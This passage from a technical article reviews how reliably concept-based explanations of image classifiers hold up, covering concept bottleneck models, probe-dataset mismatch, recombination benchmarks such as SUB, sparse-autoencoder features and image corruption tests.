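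For each source, they measured how often the concept predictions were right, both on data like the source and on the task pictures. They also compared an ordinary head, trained on the resulting scores, with an oracle head, which applies the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes and so treats every score as accurate. If the score for "striped" responds to something else, the oracle head will make errors, whereas a trained head can learn to compensate.

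| Source of concept examples | Similarity to ideal vector | Concept accuracy on source | Concept accuracy on task | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

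The abstract patterns are the out-of-domain case. A developer who tested those vectors on held-out patterns would find 98% concept accuracy, and the finished classifier would make almost no mistakes on the task. But the oracle head classifies only 21% of the pictures correctly, so the trained head must be using the scores as something other than measures of the concepts they are named after.

Concept accuracy on the task is also misleading. If the 36 classes are equally common combinations of one shape, one colour and one texture, a model that answered "absent" for every concept would be right at least 70% of the time, so the 77% for the abstract patterns is close to worthless.

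The second row has an even lower concept accuracy, but its oracle head is almost perfect. The likely reason is a misplaced threshold between "present" and "absent". The vectors point in nearly the ideal direction, so the right concepts still get the highest scores, but too many scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold. A few labelled task pictures would probably be enough to correct this. They would help much less with the abstract patterns, where the direction is wrong.

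A leakage test would not have caught the problem either. On one leakage measure, where lower is better, the faithful vectors, learned from task pictures, scored 0.56, and those learned from abstract patterns scored 0.41. The faithful vectors scored worse because a trained head can exploit extra information even when every concept is correct, so leakage and faithfulness need separate checks.

### What a change of domain can add to the error

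Most developers have no concept labels for their task pictures and can't build such a table. Schmalwasser and colleagues borrow a result from domain-adaptation theory that limits how large the unknown error can be:

task error ≤ probe error + ½d + Ω + λ

- The **task error** is the average absolute difference between the concept scores and the true concepts on task pictures. This is what the developer wants to know.
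- The **probe error** is the same quantity on data like the probe dataset, where labels exist.
- The **divergence d** measures how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of representations apart. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 2 if they are completely separable.
- The **sampling term Ω** allows for having only a limited number of pictures. It shrinks with more pictures, and it grows with the flexibility of the concept classifier and the confidence required.
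- The **shared-rule term λ** is the lowest combined error that any single concept classifier of the chosen type could achieve on both datasets.

If the developer always uses the same type of concept classifier and the same number of pictures, Ω stays constant. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because they assume that the two datasets contain different pictures but define each concept the same way. The main terms left to compare are d and the probe error.

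The assumption about λ is the weak point. Two datasets can use the same name for different things, as when "body" in one stands for a bird's upper parts in the other. Even a shared definition isn't enough, because the concept classifier is usually linear. "Striped" may mean the same thing on a zebra and on wallpaper, but λ is small only if a single direction in the backbone's representation identifies stripes on both.

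### Auditing a probe dataset without concept labels

The divergence leads to an audit that needs no concept labels for the task:

1. Collect equal numbers of pictures from the probe dataset and from the task. Pass them through the frozen backbone and keep the representations from the layer where the concept vectors will operate.
2. Train a linear classifier, called a discriminator, to tell which dataset each representation came from.
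3. Measure its error rate ε on pictures it has not seen.
4. Compute d = 2(1 − 2ε).
5. Repeat this for every candidate probe dataset, with the same layer and the same number of pictures, and compare the values of d.

Suppose the discriminator is wrong on only 5% of the pictures, so ε = 0.05. Then d = 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, close to the maximum. The probe pictures look very different to the backbone, and concept vectors learned from them may not carry over. If ε = 0.5, the discriminator is guessing, and d = 2(1 − 1) = 0. In that case, the audit gives no reason to expect extra error on the task. (On a finite sample, ε can land slightly above 0.5 and make the estimate slightly negative.)

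The result is more useful for ranking probe datasets than for guaranteeing anything about one of them. With d = 1.8, the bound on task error is 0.9 plus the other terms, while random yes-or-no answers would have an error of only 0.5. The true error may be far below the bound. A discriminator can also detect a difference, such as image sharpness, that the concept vector ignores. A d of 0 does not rule out bad concept labels in the probe dataset, because the discriminator is not given the labels.

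The ranking is useful only if a higher d goes with a larger loss of concept accuracy. On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared every pairing of their four sources and found a correlation above 0.9 between d and the actual change in concept error. They repeated the test with CUB and Broden, after matching concepts such as "bill" and "beak", and found a correlation above 0.85. The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two datasets give only four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself.

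Unlike the simple audit, their procedure took each concept's positive examples from one dataset and its negative examples from the other, to imitate a developer who has no positive examples from the task. This can cause the same problem as the pinstriped "CEO" vector. If every example of a beak comes from Broden and every counterexample from CUB, the vector may learn to distinguish the datasets instead of detecting beaks. Half of the training set also comes from the task domain, which makes it harder for a discriminator to separate from other task pictures. Values of d from this procedure are therefore not comparable with values from a probe set taken entirely from outside the task domain.

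If the best available probe dataset still has a high d, the developer can label some task pictures or adapt the concept vectors to the new data. Even a small labelled sample is enough to measure ROC-AUC for each concept directly.

### When another model supplies the labels

Label-free CBMs don't need a probe dataset from another source, because a vision-language model labels the task's own images. However, that model's mistakes carry over into the concept vectors. The harm depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number.

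If a labelling model tags pictures with "boat" whenever it detects water, a "boat" vector learned from those labels will represent water instead of boats. Adding more pictures labelled this way won't help, because the model will also tag empty lakes with "boat".

Schmalwasser and colleagues express the condition mathematically. Training a linear concept layer stops when its remaining errors, measured against the supplied labels, no longer vary with any of the backbone's activations. The vectors are then also the best ones for the true labels if, for every concept and every activation,

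average of (supplied label − true label) × activation = 0.

Suppose that two of four pictures without boats show water and two show dry land, and that an activation is +1 for water and −1 for land. The labelling model wrongly adds "boat" to two of the pictures. We average the activation over all four, counting the correctly labelled pictures as 0. If both errors are on water pictures, the average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and training will push the "boat" vector towards water. If one error is on a water picture and the other on a land picture, the average is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0, and the errors cancel out.

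Randomly flipped labels don't meet this condition exactly, but the damage is mild. If a quarter of all labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. A model trained on these labels learns scores closer to 0.5, but pictures with the concept still score higher than those without it, and 0.5 is still the right threshold.

The Elements results show how large the difference can be. All the models in this table learned their concepts from the task pictures.

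| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy on task | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Grounding DINO is a model that detects objects described in words. Its labels led to the highest concept accuracy of the three labelling models, but its oracle head barely beat random guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time. The researchers found that Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, which lowers concept accuracy only slightly when most concepts are absent.

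To detect systematic mistakes, the researchers correlate each labelling model's errors with the backbone's activations. All three models had clearly correlated errors on Elements and on the first 50 attributes of CUB, while random flips showed no such pattern. But the size of the correlation is a poor guide to choosing a model. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), and the researchers prefer it by this criterion, even though its oracle head did worst. The differences are small, and an average over all concepts can hide a few that failed completely.

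The problem is probably less severe on real photographs than on Elements, whose pictures are geometric shapes on a white background. The researchers attribute Grounding DINO's failures there to its training on natural images. The CUB result suggests that systematic errors also occur on photographs, but the researchers had no ideal head for CUB to measure the harm against. The correlation test is also limited in practice because it needs true concept labels for at least some task pictures. With those labels, a developer can check the concept scores directly and use the correlations to find out why the scores fail.

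### Concept scores that survived a change of background

Some post-hoc explanations hold up on shifted pictures. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) replace the concept vector with a region of the representation space. TCAV relies on a flat boundary to separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. Such a boundary may fail for stripes, because tigers and zebras may lie in distant parts of the space, with stripeless animals such as lions and cows between them. A concept activation region can have a curved boundary and consist of several clusters. The concept's score for a class, called TCAR, is the share of that class's pictures that fall inside the region.

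Researchers cut the birds out of the CUB test photographs and pasted them onto random scenes. They compared each species' TCAR scores with the true share of its pictures that have each attribute. The correlation was 0.86 on the original photographs and 0.82 on the new backgrounds. TCAV scores had a correlation of only 0.52 even on the original photographs. In a test on handwritten digits, the TCAR correlation fell only from 0.99 to 0.90 after the researchers altered every test image to disrupt the network's predictions.

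This is evidence that class-level scores can survive a background shift, but it does not contradict the findings on mismatched probe datasets. Crabbé and van der Schaar took their concept examples from the network's own training data and changed only the pictures to be explained, so their test provides little evidence about concepts learned from other data. A score for a whole species can also stay accurate because errors on individual pictures cancel out.

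The comparison with TCAV is not quite fair, because TCAV measures a concept's influence on the predicted class, not its presence. A network could recognize that crows have black wings without using the wings to identify them. TCAV should then give a low sensitivity to black wings, which this test would count as a mistake. Crabbé and van der Schaar also report no TCAV result for the new backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show which method lost more accuracy.

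The CUB labels are also species-wide, so the "true share" is always 0 or 1, and a region that responded to the species rather than the attribute would do just as well on this test. Ruling that out requires pictures that recombine attributes, such as a yellow belly on a bird that normally has a white one.

### Concepts in language models

Researchers often look for concepts in language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal representation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People or other models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

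A feature's name can be broader than what the feature detects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Across eight tasks with shifted test texts, classifiers built on such features often did worse than a linear probe on the raw representation.

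Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. When requests came from new sources and were disguised in new ways, a linear probe remained almost perfect, while classifiers using a few sparse-autoencoder features lost accuracy. The features helped the team find and remove misleading patterns in the training data, and removing them may also have made the linear probe more robust.

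Deliberate attacks are a greater threat. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single token (a word or part of a word) could greatly alter which of the autoencoder's features were active while hardly affecting the language model's activations.

In a parallel to the random concept vectors, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores whether the underlying language model is trained or has random weights. A feature that is easy to name may therefore reveal little about what the model has learned.

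Concept vectors can fail in some settings even though linear probes have worked on new requests. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes directions that separate factual from non-factual statements. As a conversation proceeds, statements about its topic can move from the factual side to the non-factual side, or the reverse, while generic information mostly stays in place. Someone who has tested a "factual" vector only on isolated statements should test it again on long conversations, especially on statements about the topic under discussion.

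## Testing whether a concept score follows the attribute it names

Labelling concepts in the task's own pictures avoids a mismatch between probe and task data, but it doesn't guarantee that a model learns the labelled attribute. If nearly every yellow-bellied bird in the training set also has black wings, a model can base its "yellow belly" score on the wings. This shortcut also works on ordinary test pictures, because they contain the same pairing. Detecting it requires pictures of birds that have one attribute without the other.

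### How a shortcut reaches high concept accuracy

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, calculate how well a model could guess a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose the model recognizes those other concepts perfectly, and s of them can serve as clues. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of the pictures. When it occurs, it gives the right answer for the unexamined concept with a probability of at least 1 − α. Some rule that uses only the clues then has an error of at most

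α + (1 − β)^s.

The first term is the chance that a clue misleads, and the second is the chance that a picture contains no clue at all. With ten clues, each present in 30% of pictures and right 95% of the time, the limit is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. A model could be 92% accurate on "yellow belly" without using the belly. (Raising 1 − β to the power s makes sense only if the clues occur independently. If the same pictures tend to lack all of them, the error can be higher.)

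CUB is an extreme case of concept correlation because it gives every bird of a species the same labels. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found that strong correlation makes a model more likely to confuse concepts. Post-hoc methods have the same weakness. According to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), the vectors for correlated concepts overlap, so moving a representation along one vector can also change the other concept.

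### Breaking the link with the background

Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset to break the link between a bird's species and its background. They gave each species a different type of background in the test than in training, using randomly assigned scenes from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appeared on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in the test.

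The table breaks the results down by training method and adds the concept errors. The independent CBM's head is trained on the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores.

| Model | Label error, CUB | Label error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
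| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The training method made little difference on the shifted pictures, and all three CBMs got almost half of the labels wrong. The CUB columns come from models trained on unedited photographs, so the increase in error includes any effect of the pasting as well as that of the shuffled backgrounds.

A concept error of 7% means that about eight of the 112 concepts are wrong for each picture, compared with three or four on CUB, so some of the concept scores probably depended on the background. The average doesn't show which ones. Because each bird was moved to a new background whole, the test also doesn't show whether the score for one attribute depends on the bird's other attributes.

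### Breaking the links between attributes

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 38,400 generated pictures of CUB species, each with one of the bird's attributes replaced, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak or a white pelican with a pink crown. It covers 33 species and 32 new attributes in 768 combinations, with 50 pictures of each.

Such pictures are hard to make, because image generators also depend on familiar combinations. When the researchers asked FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary blue jay. They developed a method called tied diffusion guidance. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. The method produces two pictures from the same noise, one with the prompt "blue jay with a yellow crown" and the other with "bird with a yellow crown". At first it averages the generator's noise estimates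 for the two pictures across the whole image. It then averages them only where they are most alike, and finally lets the pictures develop separately. The second picture steers the first towards a yellow crown, and the researchers then discard it. For beak shapes and plumage patterns, the second prompt names a species that has the attribute, such as a brown thrasher for a spotted breast.

They checked the results in several stages:

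1. They chose 33 species that an existing bird classifier recognized in all 20 plain generated pictures, and 45 attributes that a question-answering model could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.
2. For each of the 1,485 combinations, they generated 500 pictures and asked the question-answering model which attribute each one showed. They kept the 50 correct pictures with the most confident answers, and dropped combinations that had fewer than 50. This left 831.
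3. Volunteers examined 40 random pictures of each attribute. The researchers removed attributes that were clearly visible in fewer than 90% of them, along with combinations in which the bird had changed too much or already had the attribute.

In a separate test, people chose the attribute they saw from a list of options and picked the intended one 94% of the time.

#### What the models detected

The usual CUB concept list includes 17 of the 32 new attributes, so Bader and colleagues scored the CBMs on those 17. They counted how often each model predicted the new attribute and how often it correctly stopped predicting the old one. Some models learned from species-wide labels and others from labels for individual pictures. "Graded" labels reflect how confident the annotators were.

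| Model | Concept labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute dropped | Accuracy for these concepts on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Species-wide | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint CBM | Species-wide | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Separate network per concept | Species-wide | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | Species-wide | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| Independent CBM | Species-wide, graded | 12.9% | 94.0% | 84.8% |
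| Joint CBM | Species-wide, graded | 5.8% | 94.0% | 85.8% |
| Independent CBM | Per picture | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Joint CBM | Per picture | 27.1% | 67.1% | 83.4% |
| Independent CBM | Per picture, graded | 11.2% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| Joint CBM | Per picture, graded | 6.1% | 92.4% | 74.9% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

The independent CBM in the first row is 96% accurate on CUB. On SUB, it predicted the new attribute in 41% of cases and the old one, which was no longer there, in 48%.

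The separate networks show why both scores are necessary. They predicted "absent" almost every time, which gave them a perfect score for dropping old attributes and 78% accuracy on CUB. The models with graded labels also scored well only on dropping old attributes, possibly because their scores rarely rose above the threshold for "present".

The concept embedding model's apparent lead over the other nine did not hold up in a later test. For *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained six concept models three times each and ran them on SUB. Their concept embedding model reached 96% concept accuracy on CUB, but on SUB it detected only 33% of the new attributes and dropped 52% of the old ones. A plain CBM detected 28% and dropped 61%. Three other models, which explicitly represent how concepts depend on each other, detected 31% to 34% of the new attributes. The sixth averaged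 33%, but with a standard deviation of 18 points between training runs.

The training labels may partly explain these failures. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that much of the evidence against CBMs comes from models trained on species-wide labels, and they warn against concluding from it that CBMs can't learn to use the right features. In SUB, switching to labels for individual pictures lowered the independent CBM's detection rate from 41% to 33%. This doesn't refute their argument, because CUB's individual labels are noisy. A dataset with careful labels for each picture would be a fairer test.

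#### Whether generated pictures add a shift of their own

The CBMs learned from photographs, so some of their errors on SUB may come from unusual textures or other artifacts of the image generator. The bird classifier's success on plain generated pictures and the volunteers' success in recognizing the attributes make this less likely, but neither shows that a CBM's concept predictor works on generated pictures. A direct control would measure the same CBMs' concept accuracy on generated birds with their normal attributes. If that accuracy stayed near 96%, the new combinations would be the likely cause of the failures. The published comparison does not include this control.

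The kind of error does suggest that the combinations of attributes are the cause, rather than traces of the generator. Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, which had to choose one attribute from each group or "none". Random guessing would pick a given attribute about 9% of the time. The models found the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 92% for people, but the models picked the old attribute in 18% to 27%. There is no obvious reason why traces of the generator would lead a model to the old attribute, whereas a model that infers attributes from the rest of the bird would tend to choose it. This also matters for label-free CBMs, which learn their concepts from such models.

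Some substitutions probably changed other attributes too, because for six of the 33 species, volunteers judged the bird to be a faithful example of its species in no more than half of the pictures. These extra changes could make SUB harder, while the filtering may have made it easier by keeping the pictures in which another model recognized the new attribute most confidently. SUB is a good test of whether a score responds to its attribute, but its failure rates are not estimates for ordinary use, where such unusual combinations of species and attribute are rare.

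### Checking which part of the picture matters

Another way to find shortcuts is to check whether a score depends on the part of the image that shows the attribute. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* using saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg.

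Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trained jointly to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from a single concept had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error of at least 0.59. The learned scores must therefore have carried information about the grade beyond the concept's true value.

Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to concept models. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) found that different concepts often share nearly the same map. In one model, these concepts included brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill. A map that highlights the bill may therefore look convincing alone but not when compared with the maps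 for other concepts.

The result also depends on the method used to produce the map. Alshami and colleagues measured the share of each map's positive weight that fell on the annotated body part in CUB. Across their six models, this share was 26% to 40% with one common method and 53% to 68% with a variant of it. The models' ranking under a third method was almost unrelated to their rankings under the other two.

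#### Changing the rest of the picture

Raman and colleagues changed the pictures instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines the concept, and say a model respects locality if its score for the concept depends only on that region.

The harshest test lets an attacker change every pixel outside the region. It used simple drawings in which each position holds a square or a triangle, independently of the others. The scores of networks with perfect concept accuracy still changed by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of seven-layer networks by more than 0.9. Pixels outside the region can therefore affect a score even when the training data contain no shortcut. However, the altered drawings may not resemble any input the model would receive in use.

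Covering part of a picture is a milder change. On CUB, the researchers blacked out the area around one body part and measured how much the scores for that part changed, then covered other parts and measured the same scores. They did the same with whole objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. A score that follows its attribute should change a lot when the attribute's region is covered and very little when other regions are covered.

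| Dataset | Model | Change with own region covered | Change with another region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | Plain CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Drawn shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Drawn shapes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
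| COCO | Plain CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, covering a bird's tail changed the tail scores hardly more than covering another part did. The plain CBM did far better on the drawn shapes, where concepts are independent. This fits the idea that correlated training data cause the problem, although drawings are also much simpler than photographs.

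Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic CBMs, which represent each concept by a distribution of vectors. The results in the table only partly support that advice. On CUB, both models' scores barely changed no matter which part was covered, and on the drawn shapes both models were worse than the plain CBM at telling the regions apart. Only the probabilistic CBM on COCO told the regions apart better than the plain CBM did.

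Hiding the tail with a patch should lower a tail attribute's score only if the label describes the picture and not the species, as with the leaf over the belly. The patches are unnatural, but on CUB the researchers got similar results when they filled them with average pixel values instead of black.

Their remaining test measures the largest difference in a concept's score between real pictures with the same true value for that concept. On CUB and COCO, this difference fell to 0.14 when the training data included half of the available combinations of concepts, and the researchers advise collecting varied combinations. But a small difference doesn't rule out a shortcut. If yellow bellies and black wings always go together in the pictures, a "yellow belly" score derived from the wings would also be steady.

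### Running a recombination test

Someone with a concept model and labelled pictures can apply the same idea to their own task:

1. Use the training labels to count how often each concept occurs with every other concept, class and type of background. List the pairs in which one nearly determines the other, starting with the concepts that most affect the model's decisions.
2. Find or make pictures that break each pair in both directions. For birds, young animals, unusual plumage and species outside the training set are natural sources. Edited or generated pictures can fill the gaps.
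3. Ask people which attributes they see, without telling them which ones to expect. Use their answers instead of species-wide labels.
4. Run the same editing tool on some pictures without changing the combination of attributes, as a control.
5. Count separately how often the model detects an added attribute and how often it drops a removed one. Compare both with its ordinary concept accuracy and with a model that always answers "absent".

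Suppose a test set contains 200 ordinary photographs. Forty of the birds have a yellow belly, and 38 of those also have black wings. Of the other 160 birds, only six have black wings. The tester edits 50 brown-winged birds to add a yellow belly, and 50 black-winged birds to turn a yellow belly white. Three invented models give these results:

| How the model scores "yellow belly" | Ordinary photographs correct, of 200 | Added belly detected, of 50 | Removed belly dropped, of 50 |
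|---|---|---|---|
| From the wings | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| From the belly | 192 | 45 | 46 |
| Always "absent" | 160 | 0 | 50 |

The wing-based model is right about 38 birds with a yellow belly and 154 without one, so its accuracy is 96%, the same as the belly-based model's. Its eight mistakes are on the eight photographs that break the pairing. A tester who looked only at those photographs would suspect the shortcut before editing any pictures. Combining the last two columns would hide useful information, because the model that always answers "absent" gets 50 of the 100 edited pictures right, the same as random guessing would on average.

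If a real model detected only 20 of the 50 added bellies, the control pictures would help explain why. If it recognized 46 of 50 naturally yellow bellies after the editing tool had processed those pictures, the new combination would be the likely problem. If it recognized only 22, the editing itself would probably be causing the errors. With 50 pictures, a result of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to 54%, so a test of this size can expose a severe failure but can't rank models that perform similarly.

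## Measuring how explanations change when images are corrupted

A corruption test degrades the image without changing the bird in it, unlike a recombination test, which changes the bird. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues) compares clean and corrupted versions of each image at every stage of the model, from the embedding to the label.

### The paired test

All three CBMs in the study use CLIP's image encoder to turn a picture into an embedding of 512 numbers, which passes through the concept layer and then a linear head. The researchers built every part with clean pictures and changed nothing afterwards, so any difference between the two runs comes from the corruption.

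The models get their concepts from different sources. DCBM (data-efficient concept bottleneck model) cuts training images into segments, groups similar ones, and uses a typical crop from each group as a concept. It has 2,048 concepts for ImageNet and 1,024 for CUB. The label-free CBM starts from written concept names, 4,589 for ImageNet and 329 for CUB. The post-hoc CBM uses the same 4,589 names for ImageNet, but for CUB it uses 112 concept vectors learned from labelled attributes.

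Four of the ten corruptions (motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog) come from a standard benchmark. The other six imitate faults such as dead pixels, lost scan lines and dust on the lens. Each corruption has five levels of severity. Random pixel dropout, for example, removes 1% of the pixels at severity 1 and 22% at severity 5. The researchers set the levels using measures of image similarity before they tested any model. Even so, severity 5 of one corruption can be harder than severity 5 of another.

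### From the embedding to the label

The table shows averages over the ten corruptions at severity 5. Embedding similarity is the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted embeddings. It is the same for all three models because they use the same encoder.

| Model | Dataset | Embedding similarity | Top concept changed | Top-5 overlap | Rank correlation | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
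|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | ImageNet | 0.72 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.41 | 70% | 27% |
| Label-free CBM | ImageNet | 0.72 | 83% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 75% | 35% |
| Post-hoc CBM | ImageNet | 0.72 | 82% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 72% | 32% |
| DCBM | CUB | 0.73 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76% | 16% |
| Label-free CBM | CUB | 0.73 | 94% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 75% | 23% |
| Post-hoc CBM | CUB | 0.73 | 89% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 78% | 29% |

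Corruption changes the main reason given for a decision in at least eight images out of ten. The five main reasons are little more stable. Their overlap is 0.16, which means that the clean and corrupted lists typically share only one or two concepts.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues conclude that corruption reorders the concept layer almost completely, which is accurate for DCBM on CUB but too strong for the other cases. A rank correlation between 0.41 and 0.49 is well above the 0 expected from a random order, so part of the ranking from clean images is preserved below the top few concepts.

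The averages combine corruptions with very different effects. Gaussian noise did the most damage in every case, reducing accuracy to 5–9% on ImageNet and 3–8% on CUB. Patch masking was the mildest corruption on ImageNet, where it lowered the label-free CBM's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. On CUB, it lowered the same type of model's accuracy by 58 points, probably because a patch can hide the small markings that distinguish species.

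### Why a small change reorders the concepts

One photograph in the study shows a sulphur-crested cockatoo. Random pixel dropout at severity 3 removes 7% of the pixels and leaves the bird easy to recognize, but DCBM's label changes to "American egret".

DCBM passes its concept scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With 2,048 concepts that all score about the same, each number is close to 1/2,048, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. For the cockatoo, the top concept's activation falls from 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁴. This small fall matters because the head uses standardized values, and the concept's activation has a standard deviation of only 3 × 10⁻⁵ across clean pictures. The fall is more than two and a half standard deviations, and it lowers the standardized value from +4.4 to +1.6. Without this strong evidence for the cockatoo, the model predicts egret.

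The numbers are tiny partly because of the units. Multiplying every activation by 1,000 would also multiply the standard deviation by 1,000 and leave the standardized values unchanged. Dropping a few pixels still changed the concept's activation by more than it usually varies from one clean photograph to another.

Similarly, an embedding can seem stable while the concept layer seems unstable, because the embeddings of all photographs have a large component in common. Suppose every photograph's embedding has an 8 in first place and only the other two places vary. A clean picture has the embedding (8, 3, 0) and its noisy copy has (8, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 64/73, or 0.88. Standardization subtracts what all photographs have in common, leaving (3, 0) and (0, 3), whose similarity is 0. The noise had already destroyed everything distinctive in the picture's embedding, but the shared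 8 kept the cosine similarity high.

CLIP embeddings of unrelated photographs also tend to be similar, so a similarity of 0.72 is hard to judge without a baseline for unrelated pictures, which Zhang, Prasse and colleagues do not report. They acknowledge that their measurements can't show how much of the lost accuracy each stage causes. On ImageNet, much of the loss probably begins in the encoder, since a linear probe on the same embeddings loses about as much accuracy as the CBMs do.

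#### What the softmax explains

The label-free and post-hoc CBMs have no softmax, yet their top concept still changes in 82% to 94% of images, so the softmax can't be the main cause of the reordering. On ImageNet, the ranking of corruptions from most to least harmful is also the same for all three models.

Only DCBM has microscopic activations, and it also has the highest rate of reordering. The researchers attribute that higher rate to the softmax. But DCBM also takes its concepts from image crops, while the other two use names or labelled attributes, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Running DCBM with and without its softmax on the same crops would isolate the softmax's effect.

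### Explanations that change while the label stays right

Severe corruption at least shows up as lost accuracy. Mild corruption can change the explanation with almost no such warning. The clearest example is the lightest fog on CIFAR-10, which Zhang, Prasse and colleagues used as a third dataset:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in light fog | Top concept changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
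| DCBM | 95% | 95% | 43% | 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 95% | 94% | 25% | 0.97 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 95% | 95% | 31% | 0.95 |

The high rank correlations suggest that most of these changes are swaps between concepts that were already near the top. Sensor faults had a stronger effect. With 1% of the pixels missing, DCBM was still 93% accurate on CIFAR-10, but its top concept had changed in 78% of the images.

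In the cockatoo photograph, for example, motion blur at severity 3 reorders the concepts about as visibly as pixel dropout does, but the weighted sum is still highest for "cockatoo".

### Removing the concepts that move most

If some concepts move much more than others, a developer could remove them. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measure this with a per-concept shift score:

d_k = average of |s_k(corrupted picture) − s_k(clean picture)|

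Here s_k is the score of concept k before any softmax, and the average covers all picture pairs, ten corruptions and five severities. Taking absolute values prevents a rise in one picture from cancelling a fall in another. For DCBM on ImageNet, most concepts have a d_k near 0.05, while the most fragile reach about 0.12.

The score compares concepts fairly only if they are on the same scale. The post-hoc CBM's concepts for CUB are not, so for that model the researchers divided each d_k by the standard deviation of that concept's scores on clean images.

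The pruning experiment had four steps:

1. Compute d_k from clean and corrupted versions of training pictures.
2. Remove the concepts with the highest values.
3. Train a new head on clean pictures, using only the remaining concepts and the model's original training recipe.
4. Repeat this for several sizes of concept set, choose the size that does best on corrupted training pictures, and test that model on the test set.

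As a control, the researchers kept the same number of concepts, chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on corrupted test images, averaged over the ten corruptions at severity 3. Differences are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Concepts kept | Accuracy before pruning | Change after pruning | Lead over random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | +1.3 | +2.6 |
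| ImageNet | Label-free CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet | Post-hoc CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| CUB | DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | +9.5 | +11.2 |
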